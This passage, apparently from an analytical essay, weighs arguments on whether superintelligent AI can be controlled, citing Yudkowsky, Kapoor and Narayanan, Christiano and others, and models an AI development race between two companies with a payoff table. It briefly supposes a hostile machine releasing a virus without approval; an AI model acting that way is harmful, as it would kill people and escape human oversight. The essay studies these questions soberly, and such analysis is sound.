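The best-known pessimists don't claim that control is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worried that people today have no such textbook and won't get a second try. He also said that he wasn't asking for perfection and would count any survivors at all as success.

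His 2025 book with Nate Soares has the same structure. In a passage quoted in a Lawfare review, the book predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Better techniques could make those conditions false, and evidence about how today's methods shape a machine's aims could strengthen or weaken the forecast. A proof from the halting problem would apply equally to future techniques, so it can't explain why present ones are especially dangerous.

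Some sceptics about catastrophe focus on what happens after a machine becomes capable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by people and organisations. A machine might find promising drugs within days, but clinical trials would still take years. They say many AI company chiefs and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly ignore such bottlenecks. They want a range of defences, including more effort on resilience, which is society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. They also warn against preserving the status quo for its own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

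Their argument is convincing for a machine whose users wait for permission. But a hostile machine could release a virus without approval, and slow hospitals and regulators could then hold back the response. Resilience would still help, because a country with stocks of masks and a quick way to make vaccines would lose fewer people, whoever released the virus.

The two sides disagree less about Yampolskiy's worst case than it might seem. His paper is about a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the view that AI is a "normal technology" only "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as that kind of self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues are testing how close AI is to improving itself in this way. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. Tests like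 these provide evidence about the first and third premises, which no theorem about control can settle.

### Would believing it help?

CSER argued in 2021 that if the popular accounts of the containment theorem were right, people would have to move resources away from formal verification and AI safety. Yampolskiy instead wants more funding, because "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts".

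If no design could be controllable, money spent looking for one would be wasted, though people could still work on safer, more limited machines or on ways to detect a secret project. If control is possible but can't be guaranteed, research that reduced the risk from 20% to 2% would be as valuable as ever. Negative results often change what researchers look for instead of stopping them. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is NP-hard, but in 2006 a team found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest.

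An accepted impossibility proof might also help people agree not to build superintelligent AI. Yampolskiy quotes a remark to this effect as Christiano's, but the words are from Shah's summary of an interview with Christiano. In the interview, Christiano said that people don't want to build unaligned AI, and that "the clearer it is and the stronger the case", the more they can do about it. He said it wouldn't necessarily be so bad if no alignment method worked perfectly for every machine, because a method might still work nearly all the time. It would be much worse, he said, if anything like existing techniques would definitely kill everyone, but people might then decide not to go ahead.

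A simple model shows how a higher estimate of the risk could change a race between two companies. Suppose that, if there is no disaster, a company gains 10 if it alone builds a superintelligence and 5 if both companies build one. It loses 100 in a disaster, whoever causes it, and the chance of disaster is the same whether one company builds or both do. The table shows the company's average result.

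| Who builds | Risk of disaster 1% | Risk of disaster 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 0 | 0 |
| Only this company | +8.9 | −12 |
| Both companies | +3.95 | −16 |
| Only its rival | −1 | −20 |

At a risk of 1%, the company does better by building, whatever its rival does. At 20%, it does better by doing whatever its rival does. The threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. Above that, neither company has a reason to break an agreement to hold back as long as each trusts the other to keep it, so each would need some way to check that the other is complying.

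Both companies also have to believe in the risk. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 1%, the second will build, and then the first will too. Shah said he would worry more about a race if the risk was real but not everyone agreed. An argument that persuades only the more cautious company therefore doesn't stop the race. Even if that company drops out on principle, the less cautious one will still build.

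Persuading people of the risk may not be the main obstacle to an agreement. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common view that an agreement is hopelessly difficult. Grace also notes that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race already say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. They reached that view without a theorem, and it hasn't made them stop.

A proof that turned out to be wrong could also do lasting damage. In another of the interviews that Shah summarised, the economist Robin Hanson worried about enthusiasts who leave out researchers' caveats and confidently predict doom, because people learn to ignore the subject when the doom doesn't arrive. A minister who supported a treaty because of the halting problem might lose interest after learning that engineers verify particular programs every day, even though the AI was as dangerous as before.
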